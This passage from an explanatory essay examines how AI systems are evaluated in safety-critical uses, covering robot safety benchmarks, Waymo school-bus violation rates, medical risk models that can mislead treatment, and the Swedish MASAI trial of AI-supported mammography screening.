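SafeAgentBench, which Yin and colleagues introduced in late 2024, has 750 tasks, some harmless and some dangerous. It measures how often a robot completes the harmless ones and refuses the dangerous ones. The systems tested differed widely in how many tasks they completed, but even the most cautious refused only about 10% of the dangerous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Changing the language model behind a system made little difference.

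Whether a robot refuses a task is a crude test of its safety, because many ordinary tasks are safe only if the robot takes precautions. A robot asked to cook, for example, should do so but turn off the hob afterwards. IS-Bench, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests for such hazards in 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks. It checks whether the robot takes each precaution at the right point, before or after the risky step, not only whether the room is safe at the end. A robot that puts food on a dirty plate and then washes the plate would fail, even though the plate ends up clean.

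The vision-language models that Lu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, often missed precautions. Prompting them to reason about safety first made them safer, but they often completed fewer tasks. Newer models may do better on both benchmarks.

An unsafe action alone does not reveal whether the robot missed the hazard or noticed it and carried on. Testers can find out by also asking the robot to name the hazards in each scene. Suppose a robot faces 100 hazardous scenes and gives these results:

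| | Acts safely | Acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard | 45 | 35 |
| Does not name it | 5 | 15 |

In 100 scenes, the robot names the hazard in 80 but acts safely in only 50. In 35 of its 50 failures, it had recognized the hazard correctly. If it recognized every hazard and still acted safely 45 out of 80 times after recognizing one, it would act safely in about 56 scenes. Its developers would gain more by improving how it chooses actions. But a robot may name a hazard only because someone asked, so testers should check whether asking changes what it does.

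### Failures per encounter

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes show that particular designs can fail in particular ways, which is enough reason to change them. They cannot show how often those failures happen, or whether wrong labels cause more harm than wrong actions. Test designers know how many scenes they gave a robot, but crash investigators usually start with a failure and may never learn how many similar situations ended safely. If Uber's system had changed a pedestrian's label several times on an earlier drive and the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement, nobody would have investigated.

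The school-bus incidents are more numerous, but comparing them still requires a count of encounters. NHTSA found that most incidents came after the update, but the update could still have helped, because Waymo had widely deployed the faulty software only in mid-September 2025, about two months before it finished installing the update. If there were ten incidents a month for those two months and five a month for the next six, the rate would have halved, but 30 of the 50 incidents would have come after the update. The later incidents would still show that the update did not fully fix the problem.

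The number of encounters is also easy to misread, because Waymo's statement does not specify what counts as one. Its chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). Schools in Austin have documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. As an illustration, if the cars had 3,000 encounters a week over 13 weeks, 25 violations would be about one in 1,560 encounters. If only a tenth of those encounters involved a bus that was stopped with its signals on, the rate would be one in 156.

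The number of violations is uncertain too. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone noticing. Atlanta's lower count may therefore reflect fewer cameras rather than safer driving. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

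Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars have been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws, while Waymo believes its updated cars are better. Testing either claim would require counting the active school buses that each group met, on similar roads and with the same cameras. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The same count is needed for human drivers, who were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on January 12.

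## Accurate medical predictions that lead to poor treatment

Unlike crash investigators, hospitals also have records of cases that ended well, so researchers can measure how often a medical prediction is correct. But a correct prediction can still lead to poor treatment, because a doctor needs to know what difference a treatment would make, and most models predict only whether a disease is present or what happened to similar patients in the past.

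### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

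Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

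The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to correct the error about asthma, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have had a low death rate because they received more intensive care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

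Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Trained on records from the same project, it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and doctors could inspect every score. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, perhaps for the same reason.

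An expert can delete the asthma score or raise it, but the records do not show how high it should be, because they contain too little about asthma patients treated at home. Testing the corrected model on other patients from the same hospitals would not help, because the asthma patients among them also received intensive care and the correction would make the model look less accurate. Caruana (2022) later pointed out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer but needs correcting before doctors use it to choose treatment.

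### Predicting the risk under each treatment

Some researchers recommend estimating a patient's risk separately for each treatment the doctor is considering, which van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call prediction under interventions in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. Suppose a patient with asthma has a 20% risk of dying if sent home and 5% if admitted to hospital, while another patient's risks are 10% and 8%. If doctors used to admit both kinds of patient, an ordinary model trained on those records would predict 5% and 8%, and the second patient would seem to need a hospital bed more. The separate estimates show that admission would lower the first patient's risk by 15 percentage points and the second's by only 2.

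Adding the treatment to a model's inputs is not enough to produce these estimates. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it gives a five-year risk of 15%. If a doctor changes the medication entry to "no", the risk falls to 11%. The lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication, because doctors prescribe it to people who already have high blood pressure, and the model leaves out earlier diagnoses that also raise the risk. Training only on people who do not take the medication would cause a similar problem, because they tend to be healthier.

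Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign treatment at random, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With ordinary medical records, researchers have to adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others. The adjustment works only if the records include all the important reasons, and researchers cannot confirm that from the data alone.

Many models in use do not meet this standard. British GPs use QRISK3, which predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during the study, so a person's predicted risk may be low partly because similar people in the study later took statins. Van Geloven and colleagues also cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All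 58 used data only from patients who had received the treatment, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

### When acting on a prediction makes it more accurate

A prediction can also change the treatment, and so the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to use a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though radiotherapy helps them most because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

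Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second live for at least six months. Without it, 70 of the first group still live that long, but only 30 of the second do. A model trained on past patients correctly predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%. If the hospital stops treating the second group, 20 more people die within six months.

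Suppose a second hospital has a scarce new drug for a different cancer. Before the drug arrives, 50 of 100 patients with a better outlook and 30 of 100 with a worse one live for six months. The hospital gives the drug to patients with the better outlook, and 70 of 100 now live that long. In both hospitals, a prediction counts as correct if a patient with the better outlook survives or one with the worse outlook dies.

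| | Radiotherapy, before | Radiotherapy, after | New drug, before | New drug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, better outlook | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Survivors, worse outlook | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All survivors | 120 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Accuracy and AUC rise by the same amount in both hospitals, although one policy caused 20 deaths and the other prevented 20. Both measures improve when the gap between the two groups' survival rates widens, whether survival rises in the higher group or falls in the lower one. They can also fall when a policy helps patients. If 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, halving the number in the high-risk group through treatment prevents 15 heart attacks but lowers the AUC from 0.66 to 0.56.

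Checking calibration would give some warning in the radiotherapy hospital, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes, either because treatment did not change or because the change had no effect. But poor calibration can have other causes, such as the arrival of sicker patients, and developers often respond by retraining the model. Here, a retrained model would correctly predict 30% survival for the untreated group, and the hospital would seem to have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

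The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Under these assumptions, someone who knows the old policy can tell from the change in AUC whether the new policy did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects, but they do not document this happening at a real hospital. They also note that doctors use similar scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

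Arguably, the best test is to give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction gives weaker evidence, because other parts of their care may have changed at the same time.

### Cancers that would never cause illness

Screening can find a cancer that would never have made the patient ill, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The cancer label is correct, but it doesn't distinguish these harmless tumours from those that would cause illness, so a patient with a harmless one may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for no benefit. A classifier that detected every harmless tumour would still be scored as accurate, because each one is cancer. Decision curve analysis would not reveal the problem either if it counted every cancer found as a benefit.

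Estimates of how often breast cancer is overdiagnosed vary widely. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a study of more than 57,000 women in Britain's screening programme. The study estimated that 3 women in 1,000 were overdiagnosed, or 3.7% of the cancers found at screening.

When 3.7 of every 100 cancers found are harmless, treating every cancer may still be the best policy. Suppose that leaving a dangerous cancer untreated is 20 times as bad as treating a harmless one. Treatment is then the better choice unless the probability that the cancer is dangerous is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A model that perfectly identified the harmless cancers would prevent 3.7 unnecessary treatments per 100 cancers. It would be more valuable for a type of tumour that is more often harmless, but the probability that a tumour is dangerous would still have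 to be very low to justify leaving it untreated.

A model trained on biopsy results cannot learn to distinguish tumours that will progress from those that won't, because a biopsy records both as cancer. Developers could change the training target, as researchers did with knee pain, and predict whether a tumour will progress. But doctors treat most of the cancers they find, so the records rarely show what an untreated tumour would have done. The pneumonia records likewise rarely show what happens to asthma patients treated at home.

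Developers can instead predict how much a treatment will help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of the conditional average treatment effect, the average benefit for patients with particular characteristics. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would estimate no survival benefit for slow-growing tumours and a benefit of 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones, so the hospital would make the opposite choice. These models need large trials with detailed information about each patient, or records that include the reasons for treatment. They are also harder to test, because researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment and have to compare groups.

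### What the Swedish mammography trial measured

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The software rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. For ratings of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram.

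*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one was due. The table combines both reports, with interval cancer counts calculated from the published rates.

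| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial shows that AI support can find more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false positives, but not that it reduces interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to check that the rate would be no more than 20% higher, and the result met that limit. Because interval cancers are so rare, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true fall were 12%.

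The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. If AI support had found the same 338 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

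In total, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have made the two groups similar. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Doctors would probably have found some of these cancers later if the patients had been in the other group, and some might never have caused illness.

Screening with AI found 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. It also found 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Twelve of these were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, concludes that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

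A small cancer that has not spread could be a dangerous one found early or one that would never have spread. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half*, AI support found more luminal A cancers, a less aggressive invasive type, without reducing the number that appeared between screenings. Overdiagnosis could explain this, but these cancers may also grow too slowly to cause symptoms within two years.

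Later screening rounds could help distinguish between these explanations. If AI support mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, later rounds should find more cancers in the comparison group than in the AI group, and the gap in total diagnoses should narrow. If many of the extra cancers are harmless, much of the gap should remain.

The trial has not shown whether AI support saves lives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls lower mortality a possibility and notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. Results may differ elsewhere because the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Researchers in Norway, Australia and the UK are running other randomised trials. If the methods are similar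 enough to combine the results, there may be enough cases to show whether AI support reduces interval cancers.
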